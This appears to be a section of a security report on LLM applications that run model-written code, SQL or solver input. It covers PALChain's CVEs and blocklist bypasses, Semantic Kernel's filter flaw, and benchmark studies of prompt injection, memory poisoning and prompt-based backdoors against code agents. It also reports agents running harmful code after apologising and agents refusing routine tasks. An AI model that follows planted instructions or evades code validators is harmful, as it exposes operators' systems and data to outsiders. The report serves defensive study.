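Other pipelines reach the solver through Python code that the model writes. The 2025 MCP Solver supported both methods on the same server, so they can be compared directly. In MiniZinc mode, the server sent the text to MiniZinc's own analyzer, which checked syntax, types and consistency. In the PySAT and Z3 modes, the model wrote Python, which the server restricted before running it. For Z3, Szeider describes a restricted namespace in the server's main process rather than a separate process. A user could state the same puzzle in any of these modes, but the Python modes needed extra restrictions because Python can do much more than state a puzzle.

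The choice of solver therefore doesn't determine how much an outsider could do. *MCP server for Z3/SMT solver*, a package on PyPI, Python's public software index, can either run arbitrary Python code that uses Z3 or parse formulas in SMT-LIB, a standard text format. It also matters who wrote the Python. *A Closer Look at Logical Reasoning with LLMs* (2024) notes that researchers use Z3, Prover9 and Pyke because they are easy to work with from Python, and that Prover9 is available through the Python library NLTK. A developer's own Python code can pass a formula to Prover9 without running any Python that the model wrote.

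Developers have a reason to let the model write Python, because it can be more accurate that way. *CP-Agent* cites results in which directly prompted models reached up to 65% accuracy on constraint problems with Python-based frameworks but at most about 50% with MiniZinc, probably because their training data contains so much Python. In version 4 of the MCP Solver, Szeider has retired the MiniZinc mode, and the model now writes a complete Python program in a persistent session, tests it and submits it for a final syntax check. With Claude Opus, the new version solved all 229 problems in two benchmarks. As L grows in this way, security depends more on keeping A small.

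Database query languages are designed to access stored data. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian summarize a documented case in which a chatbot translated questions into SQL, the standard database language, and ran the resulting queries. The chatbot's database account could access every table and execute any type of statement. An ordinary web visitor had no direct access to the database, but could use all of the account's permissions through the model. Instructions in the prompt against destructive operations were not a reliable safeguard. If the account could read only a table of public job postings, a visitor could extract only those postings.

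General Python has the largest L, since L includes the whole language and every installed library. The authority premise holds by default until somebody removes authority from the process, for example with a sandbox.

| Tool language | Does the tool give authority beyond calculation? | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | No, if the tool has its own parser | A simple calculator |
| Formulas passed as text | Usually little, depending on the format's other commands | LINC; Logic-LM with Pyke or Prover9; *Text2Model*; the MCP Solver's former MiniZinc mode |
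| A solver reached through generated Python | Yes, unless the developer restricts the code or its process | The MCP Solver's PySAT and Z3 modes and its version 4; *CP-Agent* |
| Database queries | Yes, to the extent of the account's permissions | The SQL chatbot |
| General Python | Yes, unless the developer restricts the process | PAL; the BSI's mathematics application |

### Is this just ordinary injection?

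The damage is largely similar to that of injection attacks, which web developers have dealt with for decades. In SQL injection, an attacker types database code into a field on a web page, and the site pastes it into a query and runs it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian find that the model usually does not create the underlying vulnerability, but carries an attacker's influence to a sink, the point where an application executes text. The same sink would be unsafe with hostile text from any source. The hotel finder is an example.

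David C objects to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection because the comparison suggests the wrong fix. Developers prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries. They write the query in advance with a gap for, say, an employee's name, and send the name to the database separately. The database engine handles queries and values differently, so it never treats the name as an instruction, whatever characters it contains. A model handles everything as tokens (words or pieces of words), so developers can't guarantee that it will treat a given part of a prompt as data. They can train models to give priority to real instructions, or label outside text as data, but these methods only make an attack harder. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and fears a wave of breaches like the one that followed when websites adopted SQL without protecting against injection.

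His prediction rests on how current models work, and a different kind of model might prove it wrong. But even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would solve only part of the problem. It would protect the expense assistant, since the taxi receipt should count only as data, but not the BSI's calculator, where the attacker is a user whose instructions the application is supposed to follow. For the calculator, the operator has to limit what the resulting program can do.

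Something like parameterization is possible when a developer can write the program in advance and let the model fill in values. The hotel search could have worked this way, with the city name passed as a plain value. Nobody can write the program in advance for a calculator that accepts any problem in words, which is why the developer wanted a model.

### Don't aligned models refuse?

Model developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions planted in documents, which makes attacks fail more often. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a test application with a different kind of sink, one that sends web requests from the server, and tried five attack scenarios on seven models. Susceptibility differed substantially between models. They conclude that the flaw lies in the application, but that the model strongly affects how likely an attack is to succeed. An operator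 who switches models can therefore raise or lower the risk without changing any other code.

A low success rate offers limited protection if an outsider can keep trying. Suppose that one attempt in a hundred works and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker can learn from failures, which raises the chance of success, but a model may also reject similar wordings every time, which lowers it. Both agencies still propose measures against repeated attempts. Alt and colleagues suggest limiting the number of prompts, partly to make attacks harder to refine step by step, and David C recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need several tries.

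Refusal also works best when a request looks harmful. The same code for reading a table of customers can be routine if the owner asked for it and a data breach if an outsider did. A model trying to help its user can therefore write the outsider's program if it mistakes the outsider's text for the user's, just as the compiler in Hardy's story did harm without being malicious.

David C cites a design rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. If a stranger isn't allowed to query the customer database, a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be allowed to either. Ordinary code can enforce this without relying on the model to recognize an attack.

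### What could anyone steal from a solver?

A solver, which decides whether constraints can all be true, is sometimes a poor target. If it receives only formula text and runs in a process without access to files or a network, the authority premise is false and the conclusion doesn't follow. An outsider might still affect the answer the user reads, which is a different kind of harm.

The objection that a solver contains nothing worth stealing fails when its process can access more than the solver needs. Tymshare's compiler contained nothing worth stealing either, but its license gave it access to the billing records. A solver that runs through generated Python poses a similar risk if its process can read an operator's other files.

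The problem itself may also be confidential. A hospital that schedules shifts with a solver must give it staff names and availability, and a company that verifies a chip design must supply at least part of the design. According to the BSI guidance, the risk to confidentiality extends to everything a model receives while working. Computing time is also valuable, and the guidance lists reduced availability among the possible consequences of running hostile code. The 2025 MCP Solver limited the time for every call, to at most 30 seconds in Szeider's tests.

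Finally, the solver may be only one of the model's tools. The Model Context Protocol, through which the MCP Solver works, launched with ready-made servers for Google Drive, GitHub, Slack and the Postgres database. David C's rule of thumb is to judge an injection's impact by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools. By that rule, the impact on an assistant connected to both a solver and a company's shared files depends on what the attacker could do with the files.

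## Checking generated code before it runs

An application can inspect each program a model writes and reject any that looks dangerous before running it. Such a check is meant to shrink L, the set of operations an outsider can express in the tool's language. Developers like the idea because it takes a page or two of code and no sandbox. There is a long public record of attempts to do this in PALChain, the implementation of PAL in the open-source library LangChain.

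### The first PALChain reports

Like the original PAL, PALChain ran whatever program the model wrote. In July 2023, vulnerability databases began to list this as a remote code execution flaw under several CVE numbers, which are identifiers from a public catalog of software vulnerabilities. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023) is dated July 3. OSV's *langchain vulnerable to arbitrary code execution* (2023) covers CVE-2023-36188, dated July 6, and GitLab's *CVE-2023-36095* (2023) is dated August 5. Corgea's *LangChain vulnerable to arbitrary code execution* covers a fourth, CVE-2023-38896. All four are rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. At least three cite the same GitHub bug report, so all four probably describe the same design flaw.

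LangChain's developers merged a fix on July 17. The change log from LangChain (2023) lists it as "Some mitigations for RCE in PAL chain" (RCE stands for remote code execution). The databases mostly list 0.0.236 as the first fixed version of LangChain. They differ only on CVE-2023-36258, for which OSV's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023) lists 0.0.236 and GitLab lists 0.0.247. GitLab cites one more code change for this flaw than for CVE-2023-36095, and 0.0.247 is probably the version in which LangChain removed PALChain from its main package.

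That removal was part of a larger cleanup. On July 21, LangChain's co-founder Harrison Chase copied PALChain and other components with known vulnerabilities into a separate package, langchain-experimental. Chase (2023) wrote in *remove CVEs* that the move made "Zero changes to functionality". Users had a week to switch before LangChain removed the old copies. LangChain told users that one benefit would be a main package with no CVEs. In a blog post about the move, it also acknowledged that a model can produce dangerous output by mistake as well as through prompt injection. Companies could now use the main library without installing PALChain, but anyone who still wanted PALChain got the same code from langchain-experimental.

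### How the validator works

The July repair added a validator, which examines the model's program before Python runs it. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, later found a way around it. The company explains that LangChain checked the program rather than the question because valid questions and prompt injections are both written in ordinary language and are generally hard to tell apart. A Python program has an exact grammar, so software can at least parse it reliably.

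The validator checks the code using a syntax tree, which represents the program's grammatical structure. In the bagel program, the line `money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost` has an assignment at the top of its tree, with two branches. One branch holds the name `money_spent`, and the other holds a multiplication, which has its own branches for `bagels` and `bagel_cost`. Each of these points is called a node. A tree is more precise than a text search because it distinguishes a function call from a harmless comment that contains the function's name.

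In the source code that LangChain later published, the procedure has four steps:

1. Parse the program into a syntax tree, and reject it if it isn't valid Python. Parsing doesn't execute anything, so a hostile program can't open a file at this stage.
2. Check that the program defines its answer under the name PALChain expects. This catches garbled output more than attacks.
3. Visit every node in the tree. Reject the program if a node imports a library or uses something on a blocklist, a list of forbidden names.
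4. Otherwise, add a line that prints the answer and run the program, with a default time limit of ten seconds.

A developer can turn off the import check or the blocklist separately. The bagel program passes both.

The check comes after the model has written its program, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker was the user or the author of a document. A perfect validator would protect both the BSI's calculator and the expense assistant even if the model were hijacked, but PALChain's validator was far from perfect.

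### Two ways around the blocklist

The original blocklist named four functions, all of which run system commands or execute text as code. According to Palo Alto Networks, LangChain's developers thought that blocking these functions and banning imports was enough. Palo Alto Networks researchers found another way to perform such operations that neither measure blocked, and reported it on September 1, 2023. LangChain put a warning on the experimental package's download page the next day and later added more functions to the list.

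The bypass is officially listed as CVE-2023-44467, which GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) dates to October 9. The entry's version numbers are inconsistent. Its description lists LangChain before 0.0.306 as affected, although PALChain had by then moved to the experimental package, which had its own numbering and was only at 0.0.51 the following February. GitLab's field for affected versions stops at 0.0.14 of the experimental package. The entry also lists no available solution, even though it cites the code change that fixed the problem. Safety's *langchain_experimental vulnerable to arbitrary code execution via PALChain* (2023) gives 0.0.24 of the experimental package as the fixed version, which is the most useful number for deciding whether to upgrade.

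On February 26, 2024, less than five months after the list was widened, a new advisory, CVE-2024-27444, reported a bypass of that fix. OSV's *LangChain Experimental vulnerable to arbitrary code execution* (2024) lists every version up to 0.0.51 as affected and 0.0.52 as fixed. The bypass was possible because the validator did not prohibit eight attributes, which are named properties that Python attaches to its objects.

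The list kept growing, from five forbidden functions in June 2024 to six in the later source code, which also forbids nine attributes. Each addition closed a known route without ruling out others.

### Why a list of forbidden names falls short

The validator has to decide whether to allow a program before it runs, using a syntax tree that shows which names the program contains but not which functions those names will refer to at run time. In Python, a name doesn't reliably identify a function, because a program can often reach the same function in several ways and can select which function to call while it runs.

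Suppose a route r is the set of language constructs a program needs in order to reach some dangerous operation, and B is the set of constructs that the validator rejects. The validator is safe if every route uses at least one rejected construct:

r ∩ B ≠ ∅ for every route r

This condition is the same for a blocklist, where B contains what the developer listed, and an allowlist, where B contains everything the developer did not list. However, a construct that nobody thought about is permitted under a blocklist and rejected under an allowlist. A developer writing a blocklist therefore has to know every route in the language, while an attacker needs to find only one that the developer missed.

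Blocklists are especially hard to write for Python because the language was designed to let programs inspect and modify themselves while running, which creates many routes to a blocked operation. New versions of Python and newly installed libraries can add more routes, so even a complete list may become outdated.

No procedure can determine, for every Python program, whether it will ever call a given function, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which is impossible. Any validator for full Python that lets no dangerous program through must therefore reject some harmless ones.

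LangChain's developers knew most of this. *Add security notices on PAL and CPAL experimental chains* describes restricting Python from within as "well-known to be a very hard problem" and warns that the checks "will not deter sophisticated attackers". It tells developers to isolate the program outside LangChain's own Python process. Isolation matters because PALChain ran the model's code with the permissions of its own process, so a single gap in the list exposed whatever that process could reach.

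### What became of PALChain

By mid-2024, LangChain had shifted from extending the list to warning people. In June, Yurtsev's *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl* changed PALChain to start only if the developer sets the option `allow_dangerous_code`. GitLab's *CVE-2024-38459* links this change to another advisory and lists 0.0.61 as the fixed version. The option makes it harder for a developer to install a Python interpreter by accident, which has some value in a library where one line of code can bring one in, but it doesn't make a hostile program less harmful.

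LangChain's main package no longer includes PALChain. A developer who tries to load it there gets an error message. The message, reproduced in Supermodel's *_load_pal_chain()*, points to the experimental package and warns that the code is unsuitable for production because of security concerns. LangChain's documentation page *pal_chain* states that the component is vulnerable to arbitrary code execution and links to the 2023 bug report.

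LangChain is also retiring the experimental package, as it announced on the download page, where the latest release is 0.4.2. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, lists the code repository as archived and unmaintained, last changed on May 22, 2026, so any further gap found in the blocklist may go unfixed. As of June 2026, the service counted about 2.5 million downloads in a month. That figure covers the whole package, not just PALChain, and probably includes many downloads by automated systems.

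### A search filter in Semantic Kernel

Microsoft's Semantic Kernel had a similar problem more than two years after the PALChain bypasses began, in a feature that was not program-aided reasoning. In CVE-2026-26030, the hotel-finder flaw, a city name from the model became part of a Python expression. An agent was exposed if an attacker could influence its input and it used the search feature with an in-memory data store and the default settings.

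As Microsoft explains, Semantic Kernel's developers parsed the expression into a syntax tree, as LangChain had done, and relied on three protections:

- The whole expression had to be a single small function, which ruled out import statements and longer blocks of code.
- The validator searched the tree for a list of dangerous names.
- Python evaluated the expression with its built-in functions removed, so that there would be little for hostile code to use if it got that far.

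The three defenses failed even in combination. Hostile code could fit inside one small function, so the structural check accepted it. The researchers' code used names missing from the blocklist and didn't need the built-in functions that had been removed. The researchers also noticed that the validator inspected only some of the node types through which Python code can refer to an object, though their demonstration didn't rely on this gap. Microsoft calls the approach "solid in theory" but concludes that blocklists are inherently fragile in a language as flexible as Python.

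The repair has four layers:

| Layer | Type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Node types | Allowlist | Permits simple constructs such as comparisons, true-or-false logic, arithmetic and fixed values |
| Function calls | Allowlist | Permits calls only to functions that the developers consider safe |
| Attributes | Blocklist | Rejects attributes that lead from an object into Python's internals |
| Names | Allowlist | Permits only the name that stands for the record under test |

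Three of the four layers are allowlists, which suit filters because they need only a small part of Python. A filter that selects hotels in Paris, for example, has to refer to a record, read its city and compare that with a fixed value. The fourth layer is a blocklist of attributes, because filters need to read attributes and the developers of a general framework can't know in advance what each application will name them. If a dangerous attribute is missing from the blocklist, the other layers still limit what an attacker could do with it.

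The new design looks much stronger than the old one, but it still evaluates a Python expression, at least as Microsoft describes it. Its safety therefore depends on the developers having chosen the permitted constructs correctly. Passing the city name as a plain value would make the validator unnecessary. (The second flaw that Microsoft disclosed, CVE-2026-25592, involved a file-transfer function that the model could call, so checking generated code would not have prevented it.)

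### Smaller tasks, similar sinks

Two other cases show that a tool's intended task is a poor guide to what its sink will accept. LangChain's LLMMathChain, which answers arithmetic questions, had the same basic flaw as PALChain three months before the first PALChain advisory. GitLab's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), dated April 5, reports that prompt injection could run arbitrary code in versions up to 0.0.131, because the component ran the model's text as Python.

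Langroid is another framework for building agents. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2025-46725, in a Langroid agent that answers questions about documents. The agent's query plan has a field for a calculation on a table, and Langroid passed its contents to an evaluator in pandas, the usual Python library for tables. An attacker who got the model to write a hostile expression in the field could run commands on the host machine.

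| Component | Intended task | Sink | Check before the flaw was reported | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMMathChain (CVE-2023-29374) | Arithmetic | Python execution | None described in the advisory | No fixed version listed by GitLab |
| PALChain (2023 and 2024 advisories) | Word problems | Python execution | None at first, then an import ban and a blocklist | Longer blocklists, then an opt-in and retirement |
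| Langroid's document agent (CVE-2025-46725) | Questions about documents, with calculations on tables | Expression evaluator in pandas | None described in the advisory | Sanitized input by default, from version 0.53.15 |
| Semantic Kernel's search filter (CVE-2026-26030) | Selecting records that match a value | Python expression evaluation | Structural check, blocklist and removal of built-in functions | Mainly allowlists, from version 1.39.4 |

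Replacing Python with an evaluator made for arithmetic can still leave an application unsafe. Later versions of LangChain used numexpr, a library that evaluates numerical expressions, but GitLab's *Langchain vulnerable to arbitrary code execution via the evaluate function* reports that an attacker could run code through numexpr in LangChain 0.0.245, and gives 0.0.308 as the patched version. A developer who relies on a narrow evaluator has to know what it accepts, which can be more than its documentation suggests to someone who only needs arithmetic.

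### What an allowlist costs

The allowlist is the only check in these cases worth defending. For a narrow task, it can be short enough for a person to read in full. The bagel program needs only assignments, numbers, names it has already defined, multiplication, subtraction and printing. A validator that allowed these and rejected everything else would accept the program and limit an attacker to little more than basic arithmetic and printing the results.

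Such an allowlist in effect defines a small language that uses Python's grammar. Writing a separate interpreter for that language is somewhat safer. A mistake in the allowlist may let generated code use the full power of Python, whereas a separate interpreter usually doesn't contain the dangerous operations that its developer forgot to restrict.

But PAL's advantage came from using a general language. The bagel list would probably make little difference on grade-school word problems, but the sorting and graph problems on which Tong and colleagues found such large gains need loops, lists and functions. Systems that reach a solver through Python also need to import it. PALChain's checks already caused a milder form of this problem. By default, its validator rejects all imports, so a program that uses a standard library for dates or algebra fails even when it is harmless. Chen and colleagues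 had expected this kind of interference when they restricted their own programs.

A developer can extend an allowlist to restore some lost functionality, but each addition needs its own review. Permitting loops lets a program run for a very long time, so the application needs a time limit. Permitting a library function means accepting everything it can do with any input, and many functions in data libraries can open files. By the time the list covers most of what programmers use Python for, reviewing it is about as hard as writing a complete blocklist.

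Ma and colleagues offer some evidence that this conflict between safety and usefulness is hard to resolve in practice. They tested 20 combinations of AI repair agent and model on fixing vulnerabilities in which a language model forms part of the attack. Each patch had to pass both security and functional tests. In their analysis of the failures, an average of 72.3% of the generated patches passed only one kind of test, so they either left the vulnerability open or broke the feature. Ma and colleagues also tested several variants of the known attack for each flaw, because a published demonstration often covers only one possible path. A patch that blocked only that path would fail these tests, much as PALChain's first two blocklists failed in practice. The agents' results don't prove that human developers would do equally badly, but PALChain's record gives reason for concern.

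A validator that can be bypassed still has some uses. It can catch generated code that would delete files by mistake, which was Chen and colleagues' original worry, because accidental errors aren't designed to get around the list. It also stops the simplest attacks, and a rejected program gives the operator something to investigate. These benefits hold as long as nobody gives the process more authority because the validator is there.

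LangChain has since dropped the idea of validation for tools with a very broad language. A threat model that a contributor proposed for the library in 2026 covers one such tool, which passes model-written commands directly to the operating system's command line. By design, the tool doesn't check the commands and relies for protection on policies that isolate the process running them.

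## How common these flaws are and how often attacks succeed in tests

The advisories for PALChain and Semantic Kernel give little idea of how many other applications run model-written code unsafely. Researchers have tried to find out by searching the source code of frameworks, testing live applications and sorting through vulnerability databases. Others have attacked code-running agents on isolated machines and counted how often the attacks succeeded. Neither kind of study measures the chance that an attacker will break into a particular product.

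### Tracing code back from the sink

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, carried out the first systematic search. Their tool, LLMSmith, looks for paths from the functions that receive a user's question to the functions that execute code. It works backwards:

1. Start at a sink, here a function that runs code or a system command.
2. Search the framework's files for that function's name, and work out which functions call it.
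3. Take each caller as the new target and repeat.
4. Stop at a function that an application would call with its user's input, or when the callers run out.

LLMSmith outputs call chains. One chain in LangChain starts at a function that sets up an agent for questions about a table, passes through a Python tool, and ends at the line that executes the model's code. LLMSmith doesn't check whether an outsider's text would make it through the whole chain, so the researchers checked each chain by hand. Skipping this check makes LLMSmith fast. It took 4.4 seconds to search LangChain's roughly 1,600 Python files, while PyCG, an existing analysis tool, had produced nothing after more than 24 hours.

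LLMSmith extracted 51 chains from 11 frameworks, and 44 of them could lead to arbitrary code execution. Liu and colleagues counted 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one let an attacker read and write files. An attacker could trigger 17 of the 20 with a prompt alone. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20, and 13 CVE numbers were assigned, including CVE-2023-36095 for PALChain. A 2023 preprint of the same work has different counts.

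Most of the flaws were simple. In 11 of the 20, the framework executed the model's code without checking it. Another five were in frameworks that restricted the code inadequately. Auto-GPT was the only framework with no vulnerability in the count, because it ran the code in a separate container, although other researchers had already found a way out of that container. Liu and colleagues chose the frameworks themselves, so the finding that ten of the eleven were vulnerable can't be used to estimate how common such flaws are in frameworks generally.

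### Fifty-one live applications

A flawed framework does harm only through the applications built on it, so Liu and colleagues searched GitHub for projects that called any of six vulnerable functions, including PALChain. They found 453 repositories and, through them, 24 working public websites. They added 27 applications from app directories and social networks, without relying on access to the applications' source code.

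A model that can't run code may still print plausible output, which makes it hard to test an application from outside. Liu and colleagues therefore asked for results that a model is very unlikely to produce without running code, such as the hash of a random string (a long number computed from the text). Only 20 of the 51 applications passed. The researchers achieved remote code execution in 16 applications, so most of those that ran code seem to have been vulnerable. They achieved SQL injection in a 17th. Fourteen of the attacks gave them lasting control of the server.

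Seven of the 16 needed no special technique. Another seven required wording that bypassed the model's instructions or safety training, and two required code that got around the application's restrictions.

The usual summary of this work is that a third of the applications were vulnerable (17 of 51), but the reasons for the 34 failures make that figure hard to interpret:

| Why the attack failed | Applications |
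|---|---|
| The application crashed or malfunctioned | 13 |
| It could not run code | 10 |
| It restricted what users could type | 3 |
| It ran code with protection | 2 |
| Other or unknown | 6 |

At most a handful of these applications were safe because someone had protected them. The two in the fourth row ran the code in the user's browser, where a hostile program can't reach the server. The figure of one third is therefore probably too low for applications that execute model-written code and much too high for applications that merely use a language model.

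The attacks worked on 14 of the 24 applications with public code (58%) and on 3 of the other 27 (11%). Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to source code helping attackers. I think selection matters at least as much, because the applications in the first group were chosen for calling a vulnerable function, while nine in the second group turned out not to run code.

### Forty-one out of 2,888

Ma and colleagues, who tested repair agents on these flaws, also counted how often an exploit requires a language model. They took 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a bug-bounty platform for AI software, and collected 2,888 unique entries for them from three public databases.

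Five researchers read the entries and reconstructed how each exploit worked. They judged 2,772 unrelated to language models. Another 75 affected language-model software but worked without the model, for example through a malicious file that did damage as it loaded. Only the remaining 41, or 1.4% of the total, needed the model to write or decide something. An earlier data set had a lower share, 11 of 1,229.

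| What the model produces | What goes wrong | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Code or expressions | The application executes them | 20 |
| Database queries | The database runs them | 7 |
| Tool choices or arguments | A tool with special privileges acts on them | 7 |
| Text or page markup | The application displays it unsafely | 4 |
| Structured output | Other software parses or dispatches it unsafely | 3 |

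Program-aided reasoning belongs in the first row, which holds almost half of the cases. The overall share is small mostly because AI software has so many ordinary bugs. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), which examines 295 GitHub security advisories and doesn't start from bounty targets, reports a similar pattern. Code injection was the most common weakness but occurred only 24 times, while command injection and unsafe loading of stored data occurred 22 times each.

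Ma and colleagues found that 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities (51.2%) were rated critical. Their comparisons with other software are inconsistent. In the abstract, the critical share is 15.5% higher than for other flaws in language-model software and 30.3% higher than for conventional flaws, but in the results section the differences are 28.8% and 35.1%. These figures are apparently percentage points. The model-dependent flaws are the most severe group in both versions, which is plausible because many of them let an attacker run code, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Severity ratings also mostly reflect how bad a successful exploit would be, so they provide little information about how often a model complies with one.

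### What bug-bounty targets can show

A sample like this is good evidence of how the flaws work and which kinds recur. It can't show what share of applications is vulnerable, because nobody has counted the applications that use each component or checked how their developers set them up. It also leaves out companies' private code.

The bounties probably affect the severity figure too. Bounty hunters have a reason to look for serious flaws, so minor ones may go unreported. Some dangerous designs never enter a database. For example, a maintainer may reasonably regard LangChain's unchecked command-line tool as a documented feature rather than a flaw.

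CVE numbers do not always match flaws one to one. PALChain's original flaw received several numbers, and one number from Liu and colleagues' search covers three LangChain functions.

New cases keep appearing. *AgentLens* (2026) lists code-injection flaws with 2026 CVE numbers in two coding agents, Aider and Roo Code. An attacker exploits one of these flaws by putting instructions in a project's README file, and another by putting them in comments in the project's code.

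### Attacks on two code interpreters

Databases record that an attack is possible, but not how often it works. Ba, Li and Li (2026), in *CIBER*, measured this for two agents that write and run code. Open Interpreter runs the model's code with no safety filter in between. OpenCodeInterpreter scans the code's syntax tree for forbidden constructs and then runs it in a sandbox. The researchers tested six models, three with each agent. Besides direct injection through the user's message and indirect injection through the agent's tools, they used two other kinds of attack:

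- Memory poisoning invents a conversation history in which the agent obeyed similar requests and received praise.
- A prompt-based backdoor adds a hidden rule to the developer's instructions, which a trigger in the user's message activates.

Each model faced 3,000 tests for each way of wording the request, covering 25 scenarios with 30 cases each. After each test, software inspected the isolated machine for effects such as altered files or stopped processes. An attack therefore counted as successful if the agent apologized but ran the harmful program anyway. Checking only the agent's reply would have missed these cases.

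Attacks succeeded in 62.5% of tests when the request described the code step by step, 55.6% when it was an ordinary instruction, and 48.4% when it contained the code itself. Without the backdoor attacks, these rates rise to 75.6%, 68.4% and 59.8%.

Ba and colleagues suggest that a description looks like a harmless programming exercise and contains no code for a filter to recognize. A model given code also tends to copy it, whereas a model given a description writes its own version, which may avoid the constructs on a blocklist. The blocklist would then fail as it did in PALChain, but without an attacker who knows what is on it. One exception to this pattern was GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was most vulnerable to explicit code, with 90.0% of direct attacks succeeding.

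The per-model results for ordinary instructions show how much the averages conceal:

| Agent and model | Direct | Indirect | Memory | Backdoor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeInterpreter, CodeLlama 13B | 55.3% | 78.8% | 74.0% | 2.4% | 52.6% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, CodeLlama 7B | 54.3% | 75.7% | 75.2% | 0.4% | 51.4% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 50.4% | 79.1% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 49.3% |
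| OpenCodeInterpreter, GPT-3.5-Turbo (extra comparison) | 62.0% | 72.4% | 66.9% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| Open Interpreter, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.5% | 69.6% | 87.1% | 28.5% | 63.2% |
| Open Interpreter, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 68.7% | 79.1% | 59.3% | 69.3% |
| Open Interpreter, GPT-5-mini | 56.3% | 58.3% | 63.6% | 13.7% | 48.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo is the only model that Ba and colleagues ran on both agents, so it gives the fairest comparison. Its average attack success rate was 60.0% on OpenCodeInterpreter, only slightly below the 63.2% on the other agent, which is weak support for their conclusion that OpenCodeInterpreter's design provides a "safety floor". The design helped a lot against memory poisoning and somewhat against direct injection, but the other two attacks succeeded more often. The three small models look almost immune to backdoors mainly because they rarely followed the hidden rule. GPT-5-mini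 had the lowest average, even without a filter, and rejected the most attacks.

### A test that skips the model

The indirect-injection column combines two different experiments. With Open Interpreter, the researchers put harmful code into the results the model reads, so the attack worked only if the model then wrote the code itself. With OpenCodeInterpreter, which runs code automatically, they replaced the model's program with the harmful code.

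The second version tests the executor, not whether an attacker can persuade the model, because the researchers supply the harmful program themselves. The result still shows that OpenCodeInterpreter's scan and sandbox together failed to stop roughly three-quarters of the harmful programs. But OpenCodeInterpreter's higher rate, 76.5% against 65.5% for the other agent, does not show that its models are easier to fool. Ba and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement gives the model no chance to refuse, yet they average the two conditions into a single rate of 71.8% for indirect injection.

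This affects an eighth of the main tests. Leaving those tests out would lower the average for ordinary instructions from 55.6% to about 52%, so the headline result doesn't depend on them. Only the Open Interpreter figures are suitable for estimating how often planted text changes what a model writes.

### What counts as an attack

A larger problem comes from the scenarios, which Ba and colleagues took from *RedCode*, an older benchmark by Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024). *RedCode* tested 19 combinations of agent and model on 4,050 requests to run risky code. Scripts then checked each container for the expected effect, or checked the output when the code only read something.

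Twelve of the 25 scenarios came from earlier work on dangerous actions, such as deleting an important file. The other 13 came from a standard catalog of software weaknesses and include ordinary programming errors, such as a badly chosen seed for random numbers. The user asked for the code in these tests, with no outside attacker involved, and running a buggy program on request counted as a successful attack.

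Agents refused operations on the operating system and file system more often than they refused buggy code. Guo and colleagues treat this as a sign of high risk because somebody may later put the buggy code into a real product. That is a fair concern about code quality but has little to do with hijacking.

CIBER adds real attack methods but keeps the same scenarios. One of its example requests is for a script that lists the files in a folder. This is a routine programming task, and an agent that refused it would be nearly useless. Ba and colleagues found that agents were best at resisting openly destructive requests and worst when an operation looked ordinary. A success rate of 55.6% therefore doesn't measure how likely an outsider is to take over a code interpreter.

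Guo and colleagues had also found that agents carried out risky requests more often when the requests were written in natural language than in code. CIBER's results agree, but they are only partly independent because both benchmarks use the same 25 scenarios.

### Tests of newer models

Most of the models in CIBER were old by 2026. *EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones and kept the model in the loop throughout. The user always gave a harmless task, and the attacker could use only indirect injection. An attack counted as successful only if records of the run and the state of the machine confirmed the intended damage.

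Attacks succeeded in 1,517 of 4,050 runs (37.46%). The attack success rate was 58.81% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 49.11% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.44% for Claude Opus 5. The choice of agent software made much less difference, with 5.41 percentage points between the best and worst of three products.

Claude Opus 5's low rate of successful attacks came with low task completion in two of those products, where it finished 30% or fewer of the users' legitimate tasks. In Claude Code, it finished 73.33%. Kuang and colleagues attribute the low attack rate partly to safety mechanisms that refuse or interrupt risky operations. Attacks succeeded more often when the planted text arrived over the network and aimed to destroy something important. Of 30 such attacks, 17 succeeded, including all ten in Claude Code.

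The 37.46% rate measures how often attacks that had already worked on one system carried over to others with no person approving each action, so it is not typical of attacks in general. Kuang and colleagues kept a case only if it had worked in at least two of three trial runs on one fixed combination of model and agent. They also turned off the prompts that ask a person to approve each action and the built-in sandbox of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

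Other tests produced very different rates. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) includes 30 ordinary indirect injections against two coding agents. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) covers attacks through skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and files for agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce published attacks on agents that operate a browser. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) covers coding agents that control robots.

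| Test | Systems | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| *AutoRedClaw* | Codex with GPT-5.4; Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.3%; 16.7% |
| *SkillSafetyBench* | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 41.8% |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | 13 models, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.5% to 8.5% |
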